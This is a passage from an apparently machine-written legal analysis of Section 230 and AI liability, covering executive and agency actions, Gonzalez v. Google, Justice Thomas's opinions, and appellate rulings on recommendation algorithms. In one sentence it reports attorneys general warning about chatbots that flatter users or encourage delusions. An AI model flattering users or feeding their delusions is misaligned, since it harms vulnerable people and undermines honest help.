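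The sponsors' own words support both sides of the question of whether Section 230 already covers AI. In June 2023, Sen. Josh Hawley's office announced a clause that "strips immunity from AI companies" in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*. Six months later, his office's *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023) stated that the bill would "clarify" that the immunity does not apply. The sponsors probably wanted certainty. Collin Walke, a data privacy lawyer, told Nolan (2025), in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*, that Hawley proposed the bill because he expected courts to extend the protection as far as they could. Walke himself thought that, under Section 230's text, AI platforms should not receive it. Carson's request to the Commerce Committee was similar.

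The Supreme Court has warned judges for decades against using a later Congress's views to interpret an earlier law. In *United States v. Price* (1960), a tax case, one side relied on what a later Congress had thought about an older provision, and the Court replied that a later Congress's views are "a hazardous basis for inferring the intent of an earlier one." The 1996 Congress enacted Section 230, so the opinions of senators in 2023 carry no special weight in interpreting it.

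*Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990) is more relevant because it concerned a failed proposal. The federal agency that insures pensions had ordered the steel company LTV to take back responsibility for its underfunded pension plans. LTV's side relied partly on the fact that Congress had considered, but not enacted, a provision explicitly giving the agency this kind of power. The Court called a failed proposal "a particularly dangerous ground" for interpreting an earlier statute. It explained that congressional inaction supports several inferences equally well, including "the inference that the existing legislation already incorporated the offered change."

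The Senate never voted on S. 1993. One senator objected, partly because a committee had not studied the bill and partly because he wanted to protect American investment in AI. Civil liberties groups opposed the bill because it might cover too many products. None of these objections depends on whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answer.

Courts occasionally give weight to congressional inaction. In *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a tax ruling against racially discriminatory schools partly because Congress had known about the ruling for more than a decade and 13 bills to overturn it had failed. Defenders of the broad reading in *Zeran* can make a similar argument, because Congress has known about that reading since 1997, has heard constant complaints about it, and has made one narrow exception. That argument works for user posts, where Congress had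 a long line of decisions to accept, but not for AI output, because no court had ruled on a chatbot when Cruz objected in 2023.

At the March hearing, Schatz raised a related worry. He did not want to "stipulate" that the original law gives platforms such broad immunity by passing a statute to cut it back. Under *LTV*, merely proposing a bill carries little of that risk, but courts do read meaning into the exceptions Congress enacts. Drafters can guard against this by declaring that the new law confirms the old one, as Congress did in FOSTA, which states that Section 230 was "never intended" to protect websites that unlawfully promote prostitution. A partial fix is riskier. If Congress removed Section 230 protection only for chatbots that harm children, a company facing a defamation suit from an adult like Holt could argue that Congress had left the protection in place for everyone else.

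## Executive pressure and the Supreme Court's response in Gonzalez v. Google

A president cannot amend a statute, but the executive branch can try to change how it works by giving orders to federal agencies, asking them to write regulations, and filing briefs that urge courts to read the law differently. Presidents Trump and Biden both disliked Section 230, and their administrations used all of these methods. The most direct attempt was the Biden administration's brief in *Gonzalez v. Google*, which asked the Supreme Court to narrow the protection for recommendation algorithms, the software that selects and ranks other people's posts for each user. The Court decided the case in May 2023 without ruling on Section 230.

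### The 2020 order

On May 26, 2020, Trump tweeted attacks on mail-in ballots, and Twitter added a link to the tweets that read "Get the facts about mail-in ballots." According to Law Street Media's *President Signs Executive Order “Clarifying” Section 230 Immunity for Online Platforms*, the link led to a page that included a CNN article calling Trump's claims unsubstantiated. Two days later, Trump signed Executive Order 13925.

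Section 230 had little to do with the dispute because Twitter wrote the label itself. The law would not have protected it from a lawsuit over the label's wording, though the First Amendment would have. Trump's order dealt with a different complaint, that platforms remove or hide conservative posts. In the White House's *Executive Order on Preventing Online Censorship*, he declared that the immunity "should not extend beyond its text and purpose" to companies that claim to offer an open forum but suppress views they dislike.

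The main rule in Section 230, (c)(1), does not require good faith, but (c)(2)(A), which separately protects the removal of objectionable material, does. Trump wanted a company that failed the good-faith condition to risk losing the (c)(1) protection too. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) described this as an attempt to import a requirement from one provision into another. Under this theory, a forum that deleted a political post in bad faith could become liable for an unrelated user's lie about Anna Holt.

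Trump could not impose that reading himself, because an executive order binds federal officials, not courts or private companies. His order directed the Commerce Department to petition the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, for new rules. It asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to consider acting against platforms that moderated in ways their public statements did not disclose. It also directed the attorney general to draft a bill and consult the states. The order asked the FTC only to "consider" action because Congress had set up the FCC and FTC to operate with some independence from the president.

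The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, sued within a week, arguing that the order punished Twitter for its speech. A federal judge dismissed the suit in December 2020 because the order gave instructions only to government officials and had not injured the group.

### The petition and the Justice Department's draft

The petition the Commerce Department filed in July 2020 went well beyond bad-faith removals. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *NTIA Asks FCC to Broaden Internet Platforms' Liability for Third-Party Content* (2020), a service would have lost its protection if it solicited content, chose which third-party content to carry or promoted that content to users. The firm thought this could leave no protection for advertising or recommended posts. Any warning label on a user's post would have counted as the platform's own content.

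Under those rules, Holt could probably have sued the search engine that returned a link to the forum post about her, because ranking results is a way of choosing and promoting them. Under current law, the search engine is the easiest case for protection. The petition would have mattered much less for a chatbot that invents an embezzlement story, since the company already has trouble identifying another provider as the story's source.

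The Justice Department, meanwhile, published recommendations in June 2020 and sent Congress a draft bill in September, which Congress did not pass. The bill would have removed the protection from services that purposely promote criminal content, and limited which posts a service could remove without risking liability. It would also have expanded the definition of an information content provider to cover anyone who comments on, pays for, or substantively alters another person's content. The drafters did not have AI in mind, but that clause would have come close to settling the case of the AI summary that distorts a newspaper report about Holt, because the distortion is a substantive alteration.

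Trump pressured the FCC partly through appointments. In late July, Michael O'Rielly, a Republican commissioner awaiting reappointment, gave a speech questioning the idea of government policing online speech. Days later Trump withdrew O'Rielly's nomination. He then nominated Nathan Simington, an official at the Commerce Department agency that had written the petition, and the Senate confirmed Simington in December. Ajit Pai, the FCC's chairman, announced in October that he would begin a rulemaking, but in January 2021 he said there was not enough time left to finish one. Trump also vetoed the annual defense bill in December, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode the veto.

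Biden revoked the executive order in May 2021, as ITPro's *Biden rescinds Trump's anti-Section 230 executive order* reported. The revocation withdrew Trump's instructions to officials but had no effect on Section 230 itself, which the instructions had not changed. Revoking the order did not mean that Biden supported the statute, since as a candidate he had told the *New York Times* that Section 230 should be revoked immediately.

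### Why an agency's reading now carries less weight

If the FCC had adopted the petition's rules in 2020, courts might have had to accept them. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute it administered, even if they would have read the statute differently. In *Brand X* (2005), a case about classifying cable internet service, the Court let an FCC interpretation prevail over an earlier appeals court ruling. The FCC could therefore have argued that Section 230 was ambiguous and that its narrow reading displaced the broad one courts had followed since *Zeran*.

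The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). It held, 6 to 3, that judges must "exercise their independent judgment" about what a statute means and may not defer to an agency simply because the text is unclear. An agency's interpretation can still persuade a court, and the Court said it is more useful if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the law and has kept to it since. A narrow reading of Section 230 that an agency first adopted in the 2020s would have neither advantage.

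Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term, but Section 230 contains no such instruction. The 2020 petition relied on the FCC's general power to make rules under the Communications Act of 1934, which contains Section 230. Opponents could cite subsection (b)(2), where Congress declared a policy of keeping the internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation."

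Two decisions in 2025 weakened the FCC's position further. In January the Sixth Circuit struck down the agency's net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, and said it no longer deferred to the FCC's reading of the statute. In June the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that a trial court hearing a private lawsuit under a telephone law did not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of that law. Most Section 230 cases are also private lawsuits, so if the FCC issued an order that chatbots or recommendations fall outside the protection, a plaintiff could cite it, but the judge would be free to disagree.

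### The agencies and the states in 2025 and 2026

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump signed *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship*, an executive order that bars federal officials from using government resources to unconstitutionally abridge Americans' speech but does not regulate platforms. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, praised the order in *Trump's executive order on free speech is good* but regretted that it did nothing to protect Section 230.

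Brendan Carr, now Trump's FCC chairman, had proposed in the Heritage Foundation's *Project 2025* policy book that the agency issue an order cutting back the immunity courts had recognized under Section 230. Shortly before Trump chose him, he wrote to four technology companies that Section 230 benefits them only when they act in good faith, which was the theory of the 2020 order. Carr's general counsel, Adam Candeub, was a key player in the first Trump administration's campaign against the law, according to Techdirt, which is hostile to both men. The FCC has not since issued a rule on Section 230.

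In September 2026 the FTC (2026) asked the public whether it should update its rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies to address how platforms help scammers. In its notice, the agency blamed tools that optimize advertisements. Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* quoted the agency's criticism that companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk." Chris Mufarrige, who directs consumer protection at the agency, told the Atlanta station WSB-TV that Google, Meta and other platforms were not doing enough.

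Section 230 is an obstacle for the FTC because it exempts federal criminal prosecutions but not the civil cases the commission brings. The commission therefore included a narrow reading of the statute in the notice. TechFreedom's *FTC’s Platform Liability Rule Violates Section 230*, published on December 1, 2026, reports that the FTC contends the law protects only passive hosting, not recommending or promoting other people's content. TechFreedom, a think tank that usually opposes new technology regulation, said the Trump administration had proposed the same theories to the FCC in 2020. It argued that Section 230's definitions cover services that pick, filter and organize content, and that Congress wanted platforms to moderate rather than host passively. The text strongly supports this argument, although the definitions describe which services qualify and do not specify which claims are barred.

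The FTC's notice has no legal force yet. Before such a rule takes effect, the agency must publish a specific proposal and hold a hearing if anyone asks for one, and companies can then challenge the rule in court. Courts would have even less reason to defer to the FTC than to the FCC, since Congress never put the FTC in charge of Section 230 and *Chevron* applied only to agencies that administer the statute in question.

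The FTC has had less trouble where Congress had already passed a law. In May 2026 it sent warning letters to a dozen websites about their removal duty under the Take It Down Act, according to Newsroom America. It could enforce that duty without first arguing for a new interpretation of Section 230.

An earlier FTC proposal, made in February 2024 under the Biden administration, dealt more directly with AI. It would have extended the impersonation rule to companies that supply the means of impersonation, potentially including AI tools, if they had reason to know how customers would use them. TechFreedom objected that the agency had not asked whether Section 230 might apply. It said the answer would probably depend on how each system works, and that a tool that augments third-party information as a search engine does would have a better claim to protection. The objection was fair, since a company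 accused under such a rule would have raised the question in court.

State attorneys general, who enforce state law and in most states are elected, have wanted Section 230 narrowed for longer than either president. In 2013 nearly all of them asked Congress to exempt state criminal law from the protection, as it had exempted federal criminal law. Congress did not, so their lawsuits remain subject to the rule against inconsistent state laws. They have adapted by accusing companies of misconduct by the companies themselves, such as deceiving customers about safety. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would be held accountable for knowingly harming children, and in December 42 wrote again about chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions. Kentucky sued the companion chatbot company Character.AI in January 2026 under its consumer protection law. These claims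 resemble the one over Yahoo's promise in *Barnes*, and they do not require the state to establish who wrote the chatbot's words.

### The White House against state AI laws

While the FTC was preparing to hold platforms responsible for more, the White House was trying to reduce state regulation of AI companies. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered burdensome, and states with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump asked his advisers for a bill to override state AI rules, but the order told them not to propose overriding state child safety laws, which matter most in lawsuits over children and chatbots.

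At Trump's direction, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models," with comments due by July 31. The theory is that federal law forbids businesses to deceive consumers, so a state that forces a company to change a truthful answer may be requiring the company to break that law. The commission voted 2 to 0 to publish the proposal. It has five seats, but Trump had removed its two Democrats in March 2025.

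This does not amount to Section 230 protection. A company whose AI falsely accuses Anna Holt of a crime cannot call the accusation a truthful output, and neither a policy statement nor an executive order can override state law on its own. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself whether the FTC Act conflicts with a state's AI law. But the order shows that political pressure on technology companies is not all in one direction. The same administration has argued for less protection when a platform recommends posts or advertisements and for fewer state rules when a company builds a model, so its positions do not make clear which outcome it would prefer in a chatbot case.

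Trump has more control over the agencies than he had in 2020. In February 2025 he ordered independent agencies, including the FCC and FTC, to submit major regulations for White House review, and declared that his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law bind the executive branch. An FTC chairman now has little room to resist, but the declaration does not bind judges.

### Gonzalez v. Google

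The Biden administration took a more direct route, asking the Supreme Court in Gonzalez v. Google to read Section 230 more narrowly. In November 2015, Islamic State gunmen killed Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American student, at a bistro in Paris. Her family sued YouTube's owner, Google, under the Antiterrorism Act, which lets American victims sue people who knowingly give substantial help to terrorists. They alleged that YouTube's algorithms had helped the Islamic State recruit by recommending its videos.

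A divided Ninth Circuit panel held that Section 230 protected the recommendations, at least where the algorithm treated terrorist videos like any others. According to SCOTUSblog's *Court agrees to hear nine new cases*, the majority acknowledged that the law "shelters more activity than Congress envisioned it would" but thought Congress should fix that. In October 2022, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case along with *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which concerned an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub and raised the separate question of whether platforms had aided terrorism.

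The Justice Department was not a party but filed a brief that December asking the Court to set aside the Ninth Circuit's judgment. It argued that Section 230 barred claims that YouTube had hosted the videos or failed to remove them, because those claims treated YouTube as the publisher of other people's content, but did not bar claims based on YouTube's recommendations. By recommending a video, the department argued, YouTube communicates a message of its own, roughly that the viewer will be interested in it, and the person who uploaded the video did not supply that message. The department added that losing the protection would not by itself make Google liable, since the family would still have to prove that the recommendations amounted to aiding terrorism.

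The argument had wide political support. Biden called for fundamental reform of Section 230 in the *Wall Street Journal* in January 2023, six weeks before the hearing. More than two dozen states urged a narrower reading, and Josh Hawley filed a brief supporting the family. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, disagreed and argued that it was meant to cover recommendations.

The family's lawyer, Eric Schnapper, opened by distinguishing claims over content that others create from claims over a company's own conduct, according to the Supreme Court's transcript. He then had difficulty explaining where the line fell. The law firm Proskauer explained that part of his argument was that YouTube creates content when it generates thumbnails, the small images that link to videos. Samuel Alito wondered whether this reasoning would apply to any way of displaying videos other than at random.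 Even Clarence Thomas, the justice most critical of Section 230, doubted that an algorithm was aiding terrorists if it recommended their videos by the same method it used for cooking videos.

Elena Kagan told Malcolm Stewart, who argued for the government, that nearly every way of presenting content involves some choice of order, so his reading would invite lawsuits over all of it. Stewart replied that few of those suits would succeed, but Brett Kavanaugh worried about the cost of the ones that failed. AI Business' *The US Supreme Court, Google and the Future of Free Speech* reported that he and Kagan both thought the matter better suited to Congress, and Kagan drew a laugh by saying that the justices were "not the nine greatest experts on the internet." Earlier in the argument she had seemed open to the idea that courts had read Section 230 too broadly, but she doubted the Court could draw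 a better line.

Neil Gorsuch raised generative AI less than three months after the release of ChatGPT. He disliked the Ninth Circuit's reliance on "neutral tools," a phrase that does not appear in the statute, and pointed out that software following neutral rules can still create content. For example, he said, "artificial intelligence generates poetry" and polemics. He said such output would go "beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and would not be protected.

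Gorsuch took the verbs "pick," "choose," "analyze" and "digest" from the statute's definition of an interactive computer service. His reasoning therefore counts against Section 230 protection for a chatbot that composes something new, but it does not clearly count against protection for an AI summary, which a company could call a digest. He also rejected the argument that a model is protected as a neutral tool, since he thought neutrality did not matter if the software had produced the content.

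The remark became one of the most quoted statements on Section 230 and AI. The Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots aren't protected by Section 230, Gorsuch says* treated it as a legal conclusion. But the article's quotation continues with "Let's assume that's right," and Gorsuch then turned to recommendations, the subject of the case. He was assuming the point about AI to reach a harder question.

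Justice Gorsuch's remark about AI poetry would bind no court even if he had meant it as a firm opinion. Lower courts must follow the legal conclusions that a majority of the Supreme Court needed to reach its decision, but not other comments in an opinion, which lawyers call dicta. A question at oral argument has even less authority, because one justice asks it before the Court has voted, often to test a lawyer's position, and no other justice has agreed to it. Google's liability did not depend on whether AI poetry has protection, and neither side had briefed the point in any detail. A judge may still find the reasoning persuasive, as with an argument in a law review.

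The Court decided both cases on May 18, 2023. In *Taamneh*, Thomas wrote for all nine justices that the platforms had not aided the Istanbul attack. He reasoned that their algorithms matched content to users without regard to its nature, and that the companies had stood back rather than consciously taken part in terrorism. In a three-page unsigned opinion in *Gonzalez*, the Court declined to address Section 230 because it found that the family's complaint made essentially the same allegations as the one in *Taamneh* and appeared to state "little, if any, plausible claim for relief." It vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back.

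The Court vacated the judgment, as the government had asked, but not for the government's reasons. TechFreedom's comment on the FTC notice overstates the defeat by describing the Court as having declined to adopt theories like the FTC's. The Court did not consider whether those theories were right. It followed its usual practice of avoiding a hard question when an easier one settles the case. Still, *Gonzalez* is useful evidence about political pressure. The president, his Justice Department and more than two dozen states wanted a narrower law, the case presented the question directly, and the justices left the law unchanged.

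### Justice Thomas's separate writings

Since 2020, Thomas has used opinions attached to certiorari denials, the orders refusing to hear a case, to urge the Court to narrow Section 230. A denial does not decide who was right, and a justice's opinion attached to one is not law.

He began in October 2020 with *Malwarebytes v. Enigma Software*, a dispute between two makers of security software. He agreed that the Court should not take the case but wrote that it should consider, in a suitable one, whether the statute's text matches the immunity platforms now have. He thought that lower courts had added to the text by relying on the law's purpose. In his view:

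- *Zeran* was wrong to extend the protection to distributors that know they are carrying unlawful content.
- Courts had protected companies that select and edit other people's statements and add commentary, despite the words "in part" in the statute.
- Courts had also protected companies from claims that their products were defective, which are about the company's own conduct.

Thomas added, as the government later did in *Gonzalez*, that plaintiffs would still have to prove their cases.

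Thomas's timing invites suspicion, because he wrote less than five months after Trump's order and while the FCC was considering the petition. Two days later Pai quoted the opinion when he announced his rulemaking, so in that instance a judge influenced the executive branch. There is no evidence that the executive branch also influenced Thomas, and Kenneth Zeran's lawyers had made his argument about distributors in 1997, long before the 2020 dispute.

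In *Doe v. Facebook* (2022), a woman alleged that a sexual predator had used Facebook to contact and traffic her when she was 15. The Texas Supreme Court let her pursue a claim under a state trafficking law but held that Section 230 barred her other claims. Thomas agreed that the U.S. Supreme Court should wait, because the Texas case was not over. He wrote that if Congress did not clarify the law, the Court should do so in an appropriate case.

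By 2024, when the Supreme Court declined to hear *Doe v. Snap*, Justice Thomas was no longer willing to wait. A teacher had used Snapchat to groom a 15-year-old student, and the student sued Snap, arguing that the app's design, including its disappearing messages, made the grooming easy. The lower courts dismissed the suit under Section 230. This time Thomas dissented, joined by Justice Gorsuch. He thought the platforms were inconsistent because they call their ranking of posts their own protected speech when they challenge state laws, but describe themselves as conduits for other people's speech when someone sues them. He warned that "there is danger in delay."

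The dissent had two votes, and the Court needs four to take a case. Thomas addressed these opinions to his colleagues, but some lower court judges have adopted his arguments. In July 2026 Judge James Ho, a former Thomas clerk, dissented from a ruling that blocked a Texas law requiring platforms to monitor and filter content. Calvert (2026) argues in *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas* that Ho's reading would weaken Section 230's protection, and calls the dissent destructive of speech.

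Judges have more freedom to follow Thomas in cases about AI. A trial judge in Virginia cannot hold a forum liable for ignoring Holt's complaint, because *Zeran* is binding there. No appeals court had ruled on AI-written text when Thomas wrote, so a judge considering an AI summary could apply his point about companies that edit and add commentary, and doing so would not contradict a higher court. His arguments matter less when a chatbot invents a story, because even the broad reading of the law may not protect it.

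## Appeals courts and recommendation algorithms

The Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez* without interpreting Section 230, leaving lower courts to decide whether the law protects a company that recommends harmful posts. The lower courts' cases concern videos and messages made by people, but they are still the best evidence of any change in how judges read the law, because many appeals have involved feeds and few have involved AI output.

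Before 2024, platforms won these appeals. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their families argued that Facebook's software had spread Hamas's posts. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled for Facebook because it regarded matching content to readers as part of publishing. The same year, in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, the Ninth Circuit protected a website whose software had suggested a heroin discussion group to a man who then died from drugs he bought through the site. Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part in *Force* because he thought Facebook did more than publish when it suggested friends and groups. In his view, it was building networks of people.

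### Anderson v. TikTok

TikTok's software put a video of the "Blackout Challenge" on the For You Page of ten-year-old Nylah Anderson. The challenge encourages people to film themselves choking until they pass out. Nylah tried it and died. Her mother sued TikTok for negligence and for selling a defective product, alleging that the company knew the videos were reaching children. The trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230, but the Third Circuit revived it in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024).

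The decision depends on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court had issued eight weeks earlier. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large platforms remove and rank posts, and trade groups sued to block them. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it decides which posts to include and how to present them, much as a newspaper editor does, so the First Amendment protects those choices. *Moody* did not involve Section 230. The Third Circuit (which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware) got from one law to the other in four steps:

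1. Section 230 protects a service only if the lawsuit concerns information that someone else provided.
2. Under *Moody*, a platform that compiles other people's posts according to its own standards is engaged in its own expression.
3. Whatever is the platform's own expression under the First Amendment is also its own speech under Section 230.
4. The lawsuit concerned TikTok's recommendation, which was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not bar it.

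The third step is the weak one, and the judges supported it with only one sentence and a citation to Justice Thomas's dissent in *Doe v. Snap*. An editor who chooses which readers' letters to print expresses a view by choosing, but the readers still wrote the letters. Choosing what to print is most of what a publisher does, so it would be strange for a law that protects publishers to stop protecting them when they choose. The best counterargument is that a recommendation is a separate message, which the Justice Department argued in *Gonzalez* and Nylah's mother argued in nearly the same terms. The Third Circuit accepted this argument but relied on *Moody* to support it.

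The ruling's reach is limited, partly because TikTok agreed that the complaint described an algorithm like those in *Moody*. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether software that responds only to a user's behavior also counts as expression. They also wrote that the result might have been different if Nylah had found the video through TikTok's search function, because TikTok would then have looked more like a repository of other people's content. Claims that did not depend on the algorithm went back to the trial judge, who could still dismiss them under Section 230.

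Judge Paul Matey agreed that the suit should continue but rejected his colleagues' reasoning. He warned that mixing terms from the First Amendment and Section 230 would confuse two meanings of "speech." He argued instead from older law, under which telegraph companies were ordinarily not responsible for the messages they carried but could be liable if they knew a message was harmful. The CompuServe and Prodigy rulings made a similar distinction between distributors and publishers. He concluded that Congress used "publisher" in that sense in 1996, so Section 230 protects only the mere hosting of a video. On his reading, *Zeran* was wrong, and TikTok could be liable both for recommending the videos and for continuing to host them once it knew that children were dying. Matey's reading would change Anna Holt's case more than the majority's would, because she could sue a forum that ignored her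 complaint even if it had never promoted the post.

The majority acknowledged that its holding might be in tension with an earlier Third Circuit decision and with decisions from other appeals courts. It justified the departure by noting that all those decisions came before *Moody*.

### The courts that refused to follow it

In the Fourth Circuit's *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025), the plaintiff's father was one of nine Black people Dylann Roof murdered at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. She argued that Facebook's design had fed Roof white supremacist propaganda and radicalized him. The judges could have followed *Anderson* but ruled for Facebook. According to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)*, the majority's main point was that she could not show the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favored one type of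 content over another. Her product defect claim was therefore about what Facebook published.

Judge Barbara Keenan, who wrote the opinion, compared Facebook's ranking to a newspaper's choice of front-page stories. She acknowledged "widespread concern" about how Facebook's algorithm sorts hateful content but wrote that sorting is integral to publishing, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Claims Against Meta Over South Carolina Mass Shooting*. Judge Allison Rushing dissented in part, arguing that Facebook's recommendations could be its own speech, as JD Supra's *Social Links* reports. The Fourth Circuit's earlier decision in *Zeran* bound the panel, so the result is weak evidence of what these judges would have thought without it.

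The New York case arose from a similar crime. In May 2022, a white teenager killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo. Survivors and relatives sued Meta, Google, Reddit, Snap, Discord, Amazon and other companies, alleging that their products had addicted and radicalized him. The trial judge refused to dismiss the suits. The Appellate Division, Fourth Department's *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) reversed that decision by 3 votes to 2. (The Appellate Division is New York's intermediate appeals court.)

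The majority thought *Anderson* would defeat the purpose of Section 230. It reasoned that if a recommendation algorithm turns users' posts into the platform's own content, platforms with algorithms become liable for every defamatory post, the result Congress rejected when it overruled *Stratton Oakmont*. It predicted "the end of the Internet as we know it." The majority overstated what *Anderson* held. The Third Circuit did not make a platform liable for posts it merely hosts, and a defamation plaintiff would still have to prove fault. But the large platforms rank nearly everything they show, so in practice protecting only hosting would leave them little protection.

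The majority added that *Anderson* would not have helped the plaintiffs even if it was right, because if a feed is the platform's own speech, the First Amendment protects it under *Moody*. The judges called this a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" position for the companies. Justice Thomas had criticized the same position as unfair in *Doe v. Snap*, but the New York majority saw it as the natural result of overlapping protections under Section 230 and the First Amendment. TikTok had not raised the First Amendment in *Anderson*, so the Third Circuit did not have to address this argument.

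First Amendment protection for feeds is also less certain than the *Patterson* majority made it sound. The passages about feeds in *Moody* were dicta, as the majority conceded, and they concerned laws that told platforms what to carry, whereas *Patterson* was a suit over deaths. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a note from the law firm Crowell, cites a federal judge in California who in August 2026 refused to block a state law restricting addictive feeds for minors. The firm thinks his order casts doubt on the assumption that a platform automatically gains First Amendment protection when it loses Section 230 protection.

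The two dissenting judges in *Patterson* focused instead on the complaints' claims about features that keep people using an app regardless of its content, such as notifications in the middle of the night, autoplaying videos and obstacles to deleting an account. They argued that a company could fix these without reviewing or removing anyone's post. They would also have held that software that pushes different content to each user takes part in the "creation or development" of information, which would make the company an information content provider.

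Much of the disagreement was therefore about what the plaintiffs had alleged. The majority replied that nobody could plausibly claim the gunman would have murdered Black people if he had become addicted to "cooking tutorials or cat videos." That argument is strong for this crime but would be weak in a case where the injury is the addiction itself.

### New York's highest court takes another route

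The plaintiffs appealed to the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. The New York State Attorney General (2026) filed a brief as an outside party and asked for ten minutes to argue. Her office is among those suing Meta in a separate federal case. The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) describes the case as being about whether Section 230 immunizes the use of recommendation algorithms.

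On November 23, 2026, the court ruled for the companies by 4 votes to 3 without answering that question. An unsigned majority opinion held that the complaints against Meta, Google and Reddit did not show that the murders were a foreseeable consequence of how the companies had designed their platforms. The court said the gunman's actions were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain." The intermediate court had given this only as an alternative ground. Reuters' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* (2026) said the judges let the immunity ruling stand. The outcome did stand, but for the largest defendants the court based it on causation rather than immunity.

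Section 230 did matter for Discord, Twitch, Amazon and 4chan. The plaintiffs had argued that the law did not apply because those services were addictive, but the majority found that the complaints never specified which features made them addictive. The dissenters agreed that the claims against Discord, Twitch and 4chan failed for lack of detail. They did not separately mention Amazon, which owns Twitch.

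Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, counts the vote as 3-1-3 because Judge Caitlin Halligan joined the majority but wrote separately. He speculates that the dissent began as the majority opinion and that Halligan changed sides. Her concurrence is unfavorable to the platforms. She agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that the companies wrongfully designed addictive products, so four of the seven judges agreed on this point. She also thought the court's leading Section 230 precedent, which protects "traditional editorial functions," does little to settle whether modern platforms perform those functions. She sided with the majority because the alleged addiction had harmed the gunman, who then planned and committed the murders himself.

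The majority added a footnote limiting its conclusion to these unusual facts. Peltz (2026), in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, reports that Judge Jenny Rivera, in dissent, cited the gunman's diary, in which he called himself an online "addict." The dissenters thought a jury should have decided whether the companies could have foreseen such violence. A teenager who sues over her own addiction could therefore find a majority on this court willing to hear her case.

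### A defense the loser cannot appeal at once

Ninth Circuit judges who want to narrow Section 230 have had to argue for it in concurrences. Marsha Berzon joined the majority in *Gonzalez* in 2021 because precedent required it, but she called for a narrower reading of the law. Ryan Nelson criticized the court's precedents in *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a case about scam advertisements. Both wrote concurrences again in *Doe v. Meta* in April 2026. President Clinton appointed Berzon and President Trump appointed Nelson, and the wider group of skeptics is just as mixed. An Obama appointee wrote the *Anderson* majority opinion, and Matey and Rushing are Trump appointees. Concurrences do not change the law, and the Ninth Circuit's three-judge panels must follow *Dyroff* until the Supreme Court or a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit overrules it.

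The Ninth Circuit's most consequential Section 230 ruling of 2026 was procedural. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided on August 10, three judges unanimously dismissed Meta's appeal because it had come too early. The appeal arose from thousands of lawsuits in which families, school districts and states accuse Meta and other companies of addicting young users. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland who oversees the lawsuits, dismissed some claims under Section 230 in 2023 and 2024 and let others continue, and Meta appealed immediately.

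A party in federal court normally gets one appeal, after the case ends. One exception allows an immediate appeal if a ruling conclusively decides an important question that is separate from the merits, and a later appeal could not repair the damage. Government officials often meet the last condition because some have a right not to stand trial, which a trial destroys even if they win. Meta argued that Section 230 gives online services the same kind of right. The panel disagreed and held that the law provides a defense to liability, which an appeals court can still enforce after a trial.

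Meta's best argument relied on the text of subsection (e)(3), which states that "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state law. Meta argued that Congress would not have mentioned bringing a case if it only meant to prevent liability. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen answered that "cause of action" might cover suits for court orders rather than money, that "liability" might cover orders from state agencies, and that legislators sometimes repeat themselves to be safe. She also noted that the 1995 House bill did not contain the sentence, and that the negotiators who added it said they were making only "minor modifications," which would not describe adding a right never to face trial.

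Nguyen contrasted Section 230 with laws where Congress had been explicit, such as an antitrust provision that grants immunity from suit and specifies that this includes freedom from the cost of discovery (the stage when each side must hand over documents and answer questions) and trial. Her court had sometimes called Section 230 "immunity from suit," including in *Carafano*, but she dismissed this as loose wording in cases where nobody had raised the issue. The Tenth Circuit, the only other federal appeals court to decide the question, had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

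Defenders of Section 230, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Techdirt, criticized the ruling. A company that wrongly loses its motion to dismiss may now have to go through discovery and a trial before an appeals court reviews the error. Meta can afford that, but a small forum may settle a case it would have won and may start deleting lawful posts to avoid another lawsuit. The New York majority in *Patterson* wrote a year earlier that dismissal after years of litigation "would thwart the purpose of section 230."

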